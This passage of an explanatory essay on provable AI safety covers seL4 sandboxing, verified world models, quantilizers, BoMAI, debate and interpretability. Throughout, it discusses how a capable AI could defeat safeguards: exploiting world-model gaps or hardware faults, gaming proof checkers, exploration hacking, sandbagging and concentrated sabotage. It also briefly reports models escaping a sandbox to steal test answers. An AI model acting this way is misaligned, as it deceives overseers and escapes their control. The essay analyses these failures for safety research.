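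Suppose component A has only one permission involving other components, which is to send messages to component B. Then A can change at most its own data, B's message buffer, and the kernel's record of whether B is running or waiting. If A is an AI model, this limit holds for any program the model could write, however good the model is at hacking. The integrity theorem is probably the closest thing in software to the one-time pad. Its guarantee is similarly narrow, because B might still do something harmful in response to a message that A was allowed to send.

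The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. That record alone is weak evidence, because the OpenBSD flaw went unnoticed for longer. The contrast with everything outside the proof is more informative, because the project did find small defects in every kind of unverified code, including the code that starts the kernel, and in its assumptions about compilers and hardware.

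### Attacking a helicopter from the inside

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested seL4 in a programme called HACMS, which aimed to protect drones and other vehicles from hackers. One of the vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry pilots. In 2013, professional attackers hired by DARPA gained enough control over the original version to crash it or send it wherever they liked.

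Engineers then installed seL4 on the helicopter's mission computer and divided the software into two partitions. One held the verified security-critical code, including the code that communicated with the ground station. The other ran Linux and unverified camera software. The engineers made the same changes to a smaller quadcopter.

The attackers had six weeks and access to the source code. They started with administrator control of the Linux partition, so they could run any program there. Fisher and colleagues report that the attackers could not break out of the partition or disrupt either vehicle's operation. When they attacked the quadcopter from inside the partition during a flight, they destroyed the camera application, but everything the quadcopter needed to fly kept working. In February 2017, the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board, who did not have to touch the controls while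 rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer.

The proof is a stronger reason than the attackers' failure to expect the partition to hold against better attackers. The trial provided evidence, which the proof could not, that the proof's assumptions were reasonably accurate for a real vehicle. But it tested only some of those assumptions, because DARPA excluded physical attacks and assumed that the hardware was correct.

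### What the seL4 proofs assume

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the parts that the developers had to take on trust. These include about 340 lines of low-level assembly code in the ARM version and 1,200 lines that start the kernel. They reviewed this code by hand. The proofs also assume that the hardware behaves as modelled, and the proof that secrets do not leak excludes timing, one of the side channels.

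A model that first runs after the kernel has started cannot easily interfere with the startup code, unless it helped to write it. The assumption that the hardware works is more vulnerable. seL4's developers give the example of a cosmic ray changing the contents of memory. A program cannot arrange that, but it can sometimes cause a similar fault. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows, which it may have no permission to change. The integrity theorem is still true of the hardware described in the proof, but the real hardware behaves differently. Assuming that the hardware works can therefore involve a hidden inability premise, that the model cannot make it fail.

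The proofs also assume that devices that read and write memory directly, without going through the processor's usual protections, are absent or well behaved. The AI chips that run large models normally access memory this way, so a developer who wanted to contain a model with seL4 would also have to verify the software that controls the chips.

Even random testing can find errors in a proof's assumptions. CompCert is a C compiler with a correctness proof. In 2011 John Regehr reported that he had used randomly generated programs to find 325 bugs in C compilers, including CompCert. Fisher and colleagues explain that the CompCert bugs were in a part of the compiler without a proof and in its model of the hardware. The tests found no errors in the verified middle of CompCert, although they found errors in the middle of every other compiler. A capable model that deliberately looked for false assumptions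 could probably find more of them. Developers could use such a model too, and an explicit list of assumptions gives them much less to search than the whole program.

### Checking an action before the AI carries it out

A proof about seL4 can limit what a model does to other programs on the same computer. It does not cover the actions that people want a model to take, such as steering a vehicle or designing a drug. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending verification to these actions. Their framework has three components:

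1. A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, and how uncertain those effects are.
2. A **safety specification** states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
3. A **verifier** produces a proof that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model. If it cannot find a proof, it may instead produce an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

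The world model is necessary because most harms are outcomes in the world. Without it, a verifier could show that a motor never receives a speed command above 100, but not that the vehicle will avoid a pedestrian.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) uses the example of a warehouse robot that must deliver a package without hitting workers or other robots. Suppose the robot's AI plans to cross an aisle, which takes 4 seconds (an invented figure).

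1. The AI sends the proposed route to the verifier instead of directly to the motors.
2. The robot's sensors show that the aisle is clear for 10 metres in each direction. According to the world model, nothing in the warehouse moves faster than 2 metres per second.
3. The safety specification requires that nothing else can reach the crossing while the robot is in it.
4. The verifier calculates that anything beyond the clear stretch needs at least 5 seconds to arrive, and approves the route. If the aisle were clear for only 6 metres, something could arrive in 3 seconds, so the verifier would reject the route and the robot would wait.

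The verifier allows for every path a worker could take at up to 2 metres per second, so it does not have to predict where each one will walk. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people in this way, as a set of possible behaviours, because an accurate model of a human mind would itself be an advanced AI that nobody could easily inspect. The verification also doesn't depend on how the AI chose the route, or require a theorem about the AI's own future behaviour.

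The HACMS engineers built a similar safeguard for their helicopter, a "geofence" program that overrides other software to keep the aircraft inside a defined area. They proved the program correct and used seL4 to protect it from tampering. In the final demonstration, malware installed by a maintenance worker and malware preloaded on a camera both failed to make the helicopter leave the area.

### When the world model leaves something out

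In Delgrange's example, the AI notices a shortcut it has rarely used. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the model leaves out forklifts that also drive there. With the numbers above, a forklift travelling at 5 metres per second would cover 10 metres in 2 seconds and could hit the robot in the middle of the crossing. The proof would contain no mistake, but it would apply only to a warehouse without fast forklifts.

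Delgrange proposes that the verifier should mark such a route as uncertified until the robot has learned enough about it. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments. The proposal also requires the system to identify which parts of its world model are unreliable, which may be difficult when nobody has anticipated the problem.

Dalrymple and colleagues include uncertainty about the world model in the guarantee. Suppose there is good reason to think the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A plan the verifier has proved safe for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 10,000 and the plan has 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 90%.

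But someone has to estimate ε, and will probably base it on experience with earlier systems. An AI that searches hard for fast routes will tend to choose ones that only look good because the world model omits a danger. A capable AI that wanted to cause an accident could look for these routes deliberately. An ε that was accurate for a weak planner may therefore be far too low for a strong one. Reusing the old estimate relies on a hidden inability premise, that the AI cannot find and exploit errors in the world model.

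Developers can reduce this problem by using more cautious assumptions in the world model. If the model allowed for objects moving at 10 metres per second, the forklift would not invalidate the proof. But the robot would then need a clear stretch of 40 metres before it could cross, and in a busy warehouse it might never move.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, which is a stronger position than most work on verification takes. Dalrymple and colleagues cite them when describing one very ambitious option, in which a verifier uses world models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. Engineers would build these models in layers, much as physicists describe a fluid in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms. This would require an immense amount of computation. Even a perfect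 model of physics would not be enough. For example, whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells that people have to measure.

Andrew Dickson criticised such hopes in 2024, arguing that proofs give guarantees about symbols, not the physical world, and that people lack the models and measurements to prove much about the most serious threats from AI. The seL4 developers agree with the first point, writing that some assumptions about the physical world will always remain and that people have to check them by other means.

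Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered a similar objection, that the world is too complex to model. They include uncertainty in the guarantee, and they also reply that a dangerous AI would have to carry out complicated plans reliably. If the world is predictable enough for those plans to work, they argue, it is predictable enough for people to build adequate world models. They also point out that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes these beliefs explicit.

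Their last point is right, but an explicit assumption can still be false. The argument from dangerous plans is less convincing because an attacker needs to predict the consequences of only one plan that works, while a verifier has to rule out harm from every plan it approves, including plans that the AI chose because the world model is wrong about them. An AI might also understand the world well enough to act in it without being able to give people a model they could check.

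These objections are much weaker against proofs about seL4 or a geofence, because engineers designed most of the system they need to model. They are strongest against claims about people, economies and living things, where most of the harm from a very capable model would occur.

### Putting harm into a specification

Even with a sound verifier and an accurate world model, a specification can permit something harmful. The seL4 developers warn that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". In the warehouse, a rule against collisions does not stop the robot from parking in front of a fire exit. The robot's developers could add a rule about fire exits, but a more capable AI will probably find more ways to cause harm while satisfying all the rules. If they assume that it won't, they are again relying on the AI being unable to do something.

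Dalrymple and colleagues describe possible specifications ranging from hand-written rules for limited properties, such as staying inside a geofence, to a specification that covers everything people might want in every situation. They note that engineers routinely write specifications for automatic controllers, and that this gets harder as a system's work becomes more open-ended.

Suppose a company wants to prove that its chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who follows it and what happens next, so the proof would need a very detailed world model. The company could instead require the chatbot never to give advice it believes is harmful, but then the company would need a reliable way to find out what the chatbot believes, which a proof cannot provide. People also disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

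It is often easier to specify a stricter condition, which excludes the harm along with some harmless things, than to specify the harm exactly. For an AI that designs drugs, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest limiting how strongly the molecules it proposes could cause disease. A proof of the stricter condition may not weaken as the AI becomes more capable, but it covers only the harms that the condition excludes.

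### The halting problem

Some people object that nobody can prove a superintelligent system safe even in principle. Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) based such an argument on Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose someone had a perfect harm checker that could decide, for every program, whether running it would harm people.
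2. Take any harmless program P, and write a new program that runs P and then does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm only if P stops.
4. The harm checker could therefore decide whether P stops. By choosing P suitably, someone could use it to solve Turing's problem, which is impossible. So there can be no perfect harm checker.

The conclusion is correct, but it concerns a checker that must give the right answer for every possible program. People can still prove things about particular programs, such as the one that limits a motor's speed to 100. Engineers can also design software to make proofs about it easier. Galois, a company in the HACMS programme, created a programming language, Ivory, that cannot express every possible computation, and rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in it.

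A verifier can reject anything that has not been proved safe. This blocks some safe actions, which makes the AI less useful but not less safe. Under this rule, a more capable AI gains nothing by proposing a plan too complicated to analyse, because the verifier will reject it. The rule is easier to apply to the software that contains a model, or to the individual actions the model proposes, than to the model itself. It does not make it possible to prove existing frontier models safe, because nobody designed their billions of learned parameters with proofs in mind.

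### AI-written proofs

For years the main obstacle to verification was the effort it took. In 2017 Fisher and colleagues considered verifying all software as fully as seL4 to be well beyond what was possible at the time. More capable models could change this by finding proofs, which is much harder than checking them. Factoring 8,051 by hand takes some work, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to check the answer, without trusting whoever suggested the two numbers.

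A model can search through thousands of possible proofs, and a small checking program will reject the bad ones. ARIA summarises this as "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". The same applies to physical systems when a model can find a certificate, a mathematical object that is easy to check and implies the property engineers want. For a marble rolling in a bowl, the certificate could be the marble's energy. If that energy never increases and is too low for the marble to reach the rim, the marble will stay in the bowl, and nobody has to calculate its path. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* proposes training AI systems to find these certificates for problems such as keeping a power grid stable.

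As models improve, people could have proofs for much more of the software they rely on. Each proof would be no stronger than before, but together the proofs would cover more of the possible harm.

Early results from using AI to write formal proofs about software are promising. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark with 12,504 formal specifications, in which language models had to write a program for each specification and prove that the program met it. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Verus (which verifies Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. By February 2026, an AI prover could prove about 52% of 660 important theorems from seL4's verification, compared with 27% for earlier attempts. It proved a similar share of 451 theorems from three other security projects. In these tests, people had already decided what to prove, and for seL4 they had also published proofs.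 Verifying a new system involves more work, including finding out which statements are true.

The other difficulty is that a model may find an easier way to satisfy the checker. Suppose a developer asks for a sorting program and specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and its proof is very short. The developer also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input. If a model writes both the specification and the program, someone has to notice such an omission. This safeguard fails if the model can write a flawed specification that looks right to them. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI systems take over the search for proofs, and wants better tools to help people examine these specifications and assumptions.

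The model might also exploit a bug in the checker itself. The seL4 developers consider this unlikely for most of their proofs, because their proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL, keeps the code that people must trust as small as possible, and a separate small program can recheck its proofs. The developers are somewhat less confident in two of the tools that connect the C code to the machine code. But people wrote the original seL4 proofs and were trying to get them right. If a model is rewarded in training for every proof the checker accepts, it is also rewarded for exploiting any bug it finds, so S(c) could fall as the model improves. If the developer runs the proof through several independently written checkers, the model would have to fool all of them. ARIA also wants researchers to verify the software used to check proofs.

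### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA has put £59 million into the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first. The original aim, published in 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that verify what it does.

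The programme has since changed considerably. ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped a planned competition for a machine-learning team because it expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon anyway, and had moved the £18 million for that work into tools for modelling and verification. In May 2026 Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. According to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, ARIA also cancelled the next phase of its projects on physical systems. It had hoped to offer a safer alternative to general access to powerful models, but companies had made high-risk models openly available sooner than it expected.

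ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Its call for proposals set out eight-week cycles in which teams spend six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent red team attacks it for a week, and the teams spend the last week reviewing the results and choosing a new target. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

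ARIA gave up on gatekeepers, though not because an experiment had shown they could not work. The change moves its main demonstrations away from the physical world, where world models are hardest to get right, and towards software, where seL4 is already an example of what a proof can do.

Even complete success would leave many attacks possible. ARIA estimates that only 30–40% of the cost of cyber-attacks comes from attacks that do not rely on phishing, other deception or a compromised supplier. The estimate also excludes errors in how people configure a system. A sandbox with no software flaws might have contained OpenAI's models in July 2026, but it would not have stopped Anthropic's models from using internet access that the settings allowed by mistake. Proofs can cover some settings. For certain versions of seL4, its developers have proved that the system starts with exactly the permissions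 in a written description. However, someone still has to write that description, and if it permits an internet connection by mistake, the system will start with that permission.

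## Theorems that hold for arbitrarily capable agents

The proofs about seL4 show that it limits what a program can do, whatever the program tries to do. Other theorems concern how an agent chooses its actions or what its training rewards, and they assume no limit on the agent's ability. But these theorems are about idealised agents, and the models that companies train may not be like that.

### Choosing at random from the best 1%

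An agent that always takes the action it rates highest can do a lot of damage if its ratings leave something out. For example, a system that tries only to make money on the stock market might cause a crash. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an alternative by MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor called a **quantilizer**. It starts from a trusted base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. It ranks these actions by how well they serve its goal, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random.

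Suppose the base takes action a with probability p(a), and the action has a cost c(a) that is never negative. The quantilizer never takes an action outside the best fraction. It scales up the probabilities inside that fraction by 1/q so that they add up to 1. No action can therefore have a probability above p(a)/q, which gives

expected cost ≤ Σ [p(a)/q] × c(a) = (1/q) × Σ p(a) × c(a) = base cost / q

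If the base causes a catastrophe once in a million choices and q is 0.01, the quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000.

The agent's ability affects only the ranking, and the bound holds for every ranking. Suppose the base is equally likely to choose any of a million actions, one of which is catastrophic. An agent that wanted a catastrophe could at most rank that action first. The action would then be one of the 10,000 in the top 1%, and the random draw would pick it one time in 10,000. An agent that always took its top-ranked action would pick it every time. S(c) is therefore flat for the claim about expected cost, provided the draw is random and the base is as safe as the developer thinks.

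The condition that costs are never negative also matters. Without it, large benefits could offset large harms and give a base a low average cost, yet the quantilizer might select the harms.

Ryan Carey (2019) explains in *When to use quantilization* that, among designs that make no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, quantilizing serves the agent's goal best.

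### Choosing again and again

The bound covers one choice. If an agent makes 10,000 independent choices, each with a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%.

The bound can also grow much faster than that. Suppose a catastrophe requires three particular actions in a row, and the base takes each of them 1% of the time, so it causes a catastrophe once in a million runs. If the quantilizer chooses afresh from the top 1% of actions at each step, it could take all three with certainty, because the harmful action might make up that entire 1% every time.

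| How the agent chooses | Highest possible chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Copies the base | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Picks from the top 1% of whole three-step plans | 1 in 10,000 |
| Picks from the top 1% of actions at each step | 1 |

Choosing a whole plan at once restores the bound but makes the agent less useful. If the selection is spread evenly over the steps, picking from the top 1% of three-step plans is like picking from the top 22% of actions at each step. For a 100-step plan, the equivalent is the top 95%, which is barely different from copying the base. This is a serious limitation for coding agents, which may take hundreds of steps to finish a task. Taylor also found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, according to MIRI.

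### Quantilizers and language models

LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. But *Explained Simply: Quantilizers* points out that a commonly used method, best-of-N sampling, closely approximates it. A model writes N answers, and a program picks the best one. The chance that any given answer is picked is at most N times its ordinary probability, because it must first be among the N. The expected harm is therefore at most N times that of the model's ordinary answers, so N = 100 gives the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

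This bound applies to current models without any idealisation, but the base is now the model itself. A developer who doubts that the model is safe still has to measure how often it causes harm before any selection. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million answers in a row without a catastrophe. They would also have to be able to recognise a catastrophic answer, and the model would have to behave in testing as it does in real use. The theorem extends the base's safety to the selected answers, but evidence that the base is safe can weaken as models improve.

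The theorem fits training less well than it fits best-of-N sampling. Developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The penalty usually limits an average over answers, so a few answers can still become far more likely. Suppose the original model gives a catastrophic answer once in a million times and the trained model gives it once in a hundred. That answer has become 10,000 times as likely, yet the usual measure of distance between the two models could be as low as 0.12 bits. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 may move much further, up to 6.6 bits, but it can't make any answer more than 100 times as likely.

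A developer could test how far training departs from the theorem. A language model assigns a probability to every possible text, so the developer could write a set of harmful answers, train the model with a reward that mistakenly favours some of them, and compute how many times more likely each answer became. If these ratios stayed below a fixed cap even when the reward strongly favoured harm, the bound would be a reasonable approximation for answers of that kind. The developer could not check every harmful answer this way.

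### An agent with nothing to gain outside

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI, an agent designed to have no reason to seek power. An agent that maximises reward would normally benefit from seizing control of whatever provides the reward. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It displays text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. BoMAI maximises only its reward in the current episode. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn no reward.

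BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave until the episode's rewards are final. The claim is that BoMAI therefore has no reason to persuade the operator to do something outside, because doing so would not increase its reward. This would be just as true of an agent that knew everything, so the argument does not have to assume, as most arguments for isolation do, that a model cannot persuade someone to let it out.

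The room has to be much better sealed than a normal data centre. Cohen and colleagues propose a glass box inside two concrete boxes, separated by near-vacuums and surrounded by a metal cage that blocks radio waves. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If air leaks into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole installation with the operator inside. Cohen and colleagues think a large company could afford to build this.

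The OpenAI models that escaped from their sandbox in July 2026 had the opposite incentive. Stealing the test answers could help them because their score was not yet fixed.

### What the agent believes about its reward

The argument so far assumes that BoMAI understands its situation correctly. But it has to learn a model of the world from experience, and two world models could explain its past rewards equally well:

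- The reward is the number the operator enters.
- The reward is the number stored in a certain part of the computer's memory.

If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the two numbers have always matched. An agent that believed the second explanation might trick the operator into starting something outside that would later change the stored number.

Cohen and colleagues try to make BoMAI reject such explanations by penalising world models that need a lot of memory during an episode. Each extra unit of memory multiplies a world model's initial weight by a number β between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, a world model that needs ten extra units starts with 1/1,024 of the weight. The penalty doesn't apply to memory used between episodes. An accurate world model can therefore put off simulating outside events until the door opens, whereas one in which the current reward depends on those events has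 to simulate them during the episode.

The probability that BoMAI keeps returning to harmful world models forever provably approaches zero as β does. With a small enough β, which means a severe enough penalty on memory use, BoMAI will probably settle permanently on world models that give it no reason to interfere with the outside world. This result depends on two main assumptions. The first is that BoMAI considers the true world model from the start, which requires considering so many alternatives that it can't be run in practice. The second is that any sufficiently accurate world model that gives BoMAI a reason to interfere uses more memory than the true one.

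Cohen and colleagues offer a little evidence for the memory assumption. In ten simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole or making a robot walk, they found that successful agents in larger environments tended to have wider neural networks. This support is weak because agents for two walking tasks of the same size had networks 400 and 1,600 units wide. The assumption also concerns adding an outside world to an otherwise identical room, which these tasks did not test. Cohen and colleagues present the comparison only as a sign that the assumption is testable.

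### Before the limit

The theorem doesn't give a number of episodes after which BoMAI is safe. Cohen and colleagues have only an informal argument for the period before then. They expect BoMAI to learn that opening the door ends its rewards long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This assumes that the agent starts out unable to make such plans. That is probably false for a language model, which has been trained on text about computers, companies and human psychology before its first episode.

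Current training also doesn't produce an agent that reliably maximises the reward of one episode. Developers do train models on separate tasks and reward them for each task, but this shapes a model's behaviour without showing what the model is trying to achieve. The model might care about results beyond the task, and the theorem does not rule this out.

Researchers could look for such motives in a simulation. They could train models on separate episodes, then let them give up some reward now for more in a later episode, or for control over the computer that records the reward. Models that consistently refused would be behaving like BoMAI. A capable model might refuse because it recognised the test, so the result would be most informative for models too weak to recognise it.

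Even a perfectly unambitious agent might mislead the operator, because it is rewarded for convincing answers rather than correct ones. Drawing on debate, Cohen and colleagues suggest using the next episode to ask BoMAI for the best argument against its own proposal.

### Debate and the flaw nobody can find

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about the answer to a question and a person judges who wins. The judge doesn't need to understand the whole argument. If a false argument has 1,024 steps, the honest debater can say which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds, the judge has a single step to check.

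Researchers hope that training will bring both debaters to an equilibrium where both are honest and neither can win more often by changing its strategy. The theory works for very hard questions when the debaters have unlimited computing power. The result requires no limit on the debaters' ability, because a more capable liar faces an equally capable opponent, but the honest debater must be able to find the liar's mistake.

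Sometimes neither debater can find the flaw in an argument. Suppose one debater claims that a 2,000-bit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into four ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The opponent can run a quick test which shows that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, so the opponent doesn't know which range to challenge. This is called the **obfuscated arguments problem**, and it also arose in earlier debate experiments without anyone designing an example to produce it.

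*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side does not have to find the mistake. A prover divides its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low.

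The estimator can defeat the false argument about the 2,000-bit number without finding its flaw. It gives each of the four claims a 75% chance of being true (assuming only one range contains a factor). If the prover picks a claim at random and bets that 75% is too low, it gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 the other time, so on average it gains nothing. To profit, it would have to know which range contains a factor.

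### An estimator that exists on paper

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover, however capable, there is an estimator that keeps a dishonest prover's average winnings low. The estimator needs a fixed multiple of the prover's computing power, but that multiple includes the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. This factor is 4,096 for four claims and about a billion for ten.

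An honest prover also needs a stable argument, whose conclusion does not change much when the smaller claims are slightly uncertain. If each claim is wrong with probability at most e, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × e, for some fairly small number ρ. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies do has ρ = 4. A long mathematical proof is much less stable because one false step can ruin it. The estimator can defeat a correct but unstable argument, so instability makes debate less useful, but it does not let false answers through.

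In equilibrium, the prover answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε depends on how often the other conditions fail. Guaranteeing 95% accuracy with ρ = 2 and ten levels of smaller claims requires the prover to have a stable argument, and be able to answer every claim in it, for all but about one question in 205,000.

The proof also doesn't show that ordinary training would find a good estimator, only that one exists. It constructs the estimator by repeatedly correcting the estimator's probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking the prover's average winnings, since a prover that often gives wrong answers should earn less than a known amount. But the check works only against a good estimator, because a weak one, or one that colludes with the prover, could let a dishonest prover win more.

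The theorem has changed since 2025. The July 2026 version of the paper reports that the definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, and that three researchers who are now co-authors found and fixed it. A machine-checked proof would give more assurance.

### A safety case based on debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what a developer would need besides such a theorem. Their example is a slightly superhuman agent that does AI research in an offline data centre. It works for perhaps 12 hours and sends out a paper, and then staff reset the data centre. To show that the agent will not sabotage the research, the developer has to defend four claims:

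1. Training has brought the agent close to the best equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In that equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers at most a small fraction of the time.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. So few errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem supports the second claim, though it also requires people to judge the final step of each debate well, which Buhl and colleagues expect to be one of the hardest parts. They see a major gap in the first claim. A model might deliberately avoid trying a high-reward strategy so that training never reinforces it. They call this exploration hacking, which is close to sandbagging. One check they suggest is to keep the prover fixed and train the estimator further. If the prover's reward does not fall much, that is some evidence against exploration hacking. But both debaters may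 be copies of the same model, and an estimator that is also holding back would produce the same result.

Some of the missing evidence depends on a limit to the agent's capability. A very advanced model might understand its own training well enough to steer it, which researchers call gradient hacking. Buhl and colleagues set this possibility aside by assuming that the agent is not extremely superhuman. They also want a model to simulate the human judges, and suggest using capability tests to show that this model cannot scheme to misrepresent the judges. The theorem holds for arbitrarily capable agents, but a safety case built on it this way is valid only up to some level of capability.

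The fourth claim limits where a developer can use the argument. If the agent takes a million actions with an error rate of 0.1%, it makes about 1,000 errors. These might do little harm if they were spread evenly, but a scheming agent could concentrate them in one important paper. Continued training makes this harder by penalising errors that the debate catches, but it cannot help when a single action is enough to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues say that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably be used in such settings, and they conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques".

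*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises recent work on safety cases for alignment, including work by AISI, for justifying a system after developers have built it. In older industries, engineers use a safety case to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. This criticism applies less to the debate sketch than to a case based only on tests before release, because the sketch sets conditions for how developers train the agent, including during use.

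Experiments have given debate limited support. Buhl and colleagues report that debate helps judges reach the right answer when the debaters can see information that the judge cannot, such as the text a question is about. The benefit has not carried over to debates where the judge has the same information and the debaters are simply more capable, which is the case that matters for superhuman models. Most of the experiments also used simple debates, with few levels of breaking claims into smaller ones.

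A more direct test would train provers and estimators of several sizes on questions whose answers the researchers know but the judge does not. For some questions, false arguments should be easy to construct and hard to refute, as with the 2,000-bit number. If the prover's error rate stayed low as both models became larger, developers would have some reason to think training finds the equilibrium in the theorem. If the rate rose, the theorem would still be true but would not describe the trained models.

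## Evidence from inside the model

Researchers hope that debate will train honest models, but a developer may be unable to tell from a model's answers whether it has become honest or has only learned to win debates. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations to find out what it represents and why it acts as it does, offers another way to check. A deceptive model can control what it writes, but however capable it is, it has to compute any plan somewhere. Evidence from a model's internals might therefore stay strong when evidence from its behaviour weakens.

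### The case for looking inside

Clymer and colleagues rate interpretability strong on scalability because, in principle, an interpretability argument can take all of a model's computations into account. They rate its practicality weak because the tools of 2024 gave only a vague picture of what a model was computing, and some researchers doubted its reliability. A tool might also be too coarse to detect dangerous reasoning, or miss it when a model approaches a dangerous subject indirectly.

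Inspecting a model's internals can miss a plan to misbehave, because a model computes a plan only while making it. If the model would misbehave only after seeing some rare input, its internals may contain no such plan during testing. Developers would then have to monitor its computations while people use it or, much harder, work out from its weights how it would respond to inputs nobody has tried. An agent can also keep parts of a plan outside the model, in notes or messages to other agents.

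*Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (Hubinger, 2023) argues that testing a model for deception means competing with an adversary that may be very capable, and that this could be harder than training a model not to deceive. It therefore proposes requiring the developer to show that it understands what sort of model it has trained and why training produced it. The standard would rise with the model's capabilities, which would make this a form of renewed evidence. Hubinger would accept interpretability or any other way of understanding a model.

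He knew of no good way to measure understanding, and found fault with three candidates:

- **Checking explanations.** In a method called causal scrubbing, researchers replace the parts of a model's activity that an explanation treats as irrelevant, then check that the model still behaves the same way. An explanation that called every part relevant would pass, because there would be nothing to replace.
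- **Predicting behaviour.** A developer could predict how a model will handle new tasks by training a similar model and watching it, without understanding either. Nobody can check the most important predictions if the model is waiting for an input that testers cannot produce, such as the factors of a particular 2,048-bit number.
- **Auditing games.** In these games, one team plants flaws in models for another team to find. They measure how good the team's tools are, but not how well a developer understands its own model.

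Hubinger also wants guarantees about the worst case. An explanation that is right on average over ordinary text could still be wrong about the one situation in which the model causes a catastrophe.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more optimistic in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wants a kind of brain scan for models that is highly likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or to seek power. He would bet strongly on having one within five to ten years, but he worries that this would be too late, because he thinks AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to reliably detect "most model problems" by 2027. Even if it succeeds, a safety case would have to address the problems that interpretability misses, which might include the most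 dangerous ones.

### Probes, features, circuits and steering

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list to the next layer. Interpretability researchers try to find out what these numbers stand for.

The simplest tool is a **probe**, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. To build a probe for deception, researchers record activations during honest and dishonest answers, then choose a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is higher for dishonest answers than for honest ones. On new text, the probe computes the same sum and flags the text if the result passes a threshold. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours that he had become a "big convert" to probes because they are simple and work.

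A probe finds only what its builders have labelled. Researchers can also search for concepts without naming them first, but single neurons (the units that produce the activations) are hard to interpret because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so most neurons respond to several unrelated ones. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of patterns, using only a few at a time. Many of these patterns, called **features**, match a single concept, such as hedging or hesitating. According to Amodei, Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and used an AI system to help identify what they mean.

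**Circuit tracing** tracks how a model's features influence one another. If someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model's "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature. That feature and the one for "capital" then activate "Austin". By 2025 Anthropic had manually found only a small number of circuits and expected a model to contain millions.

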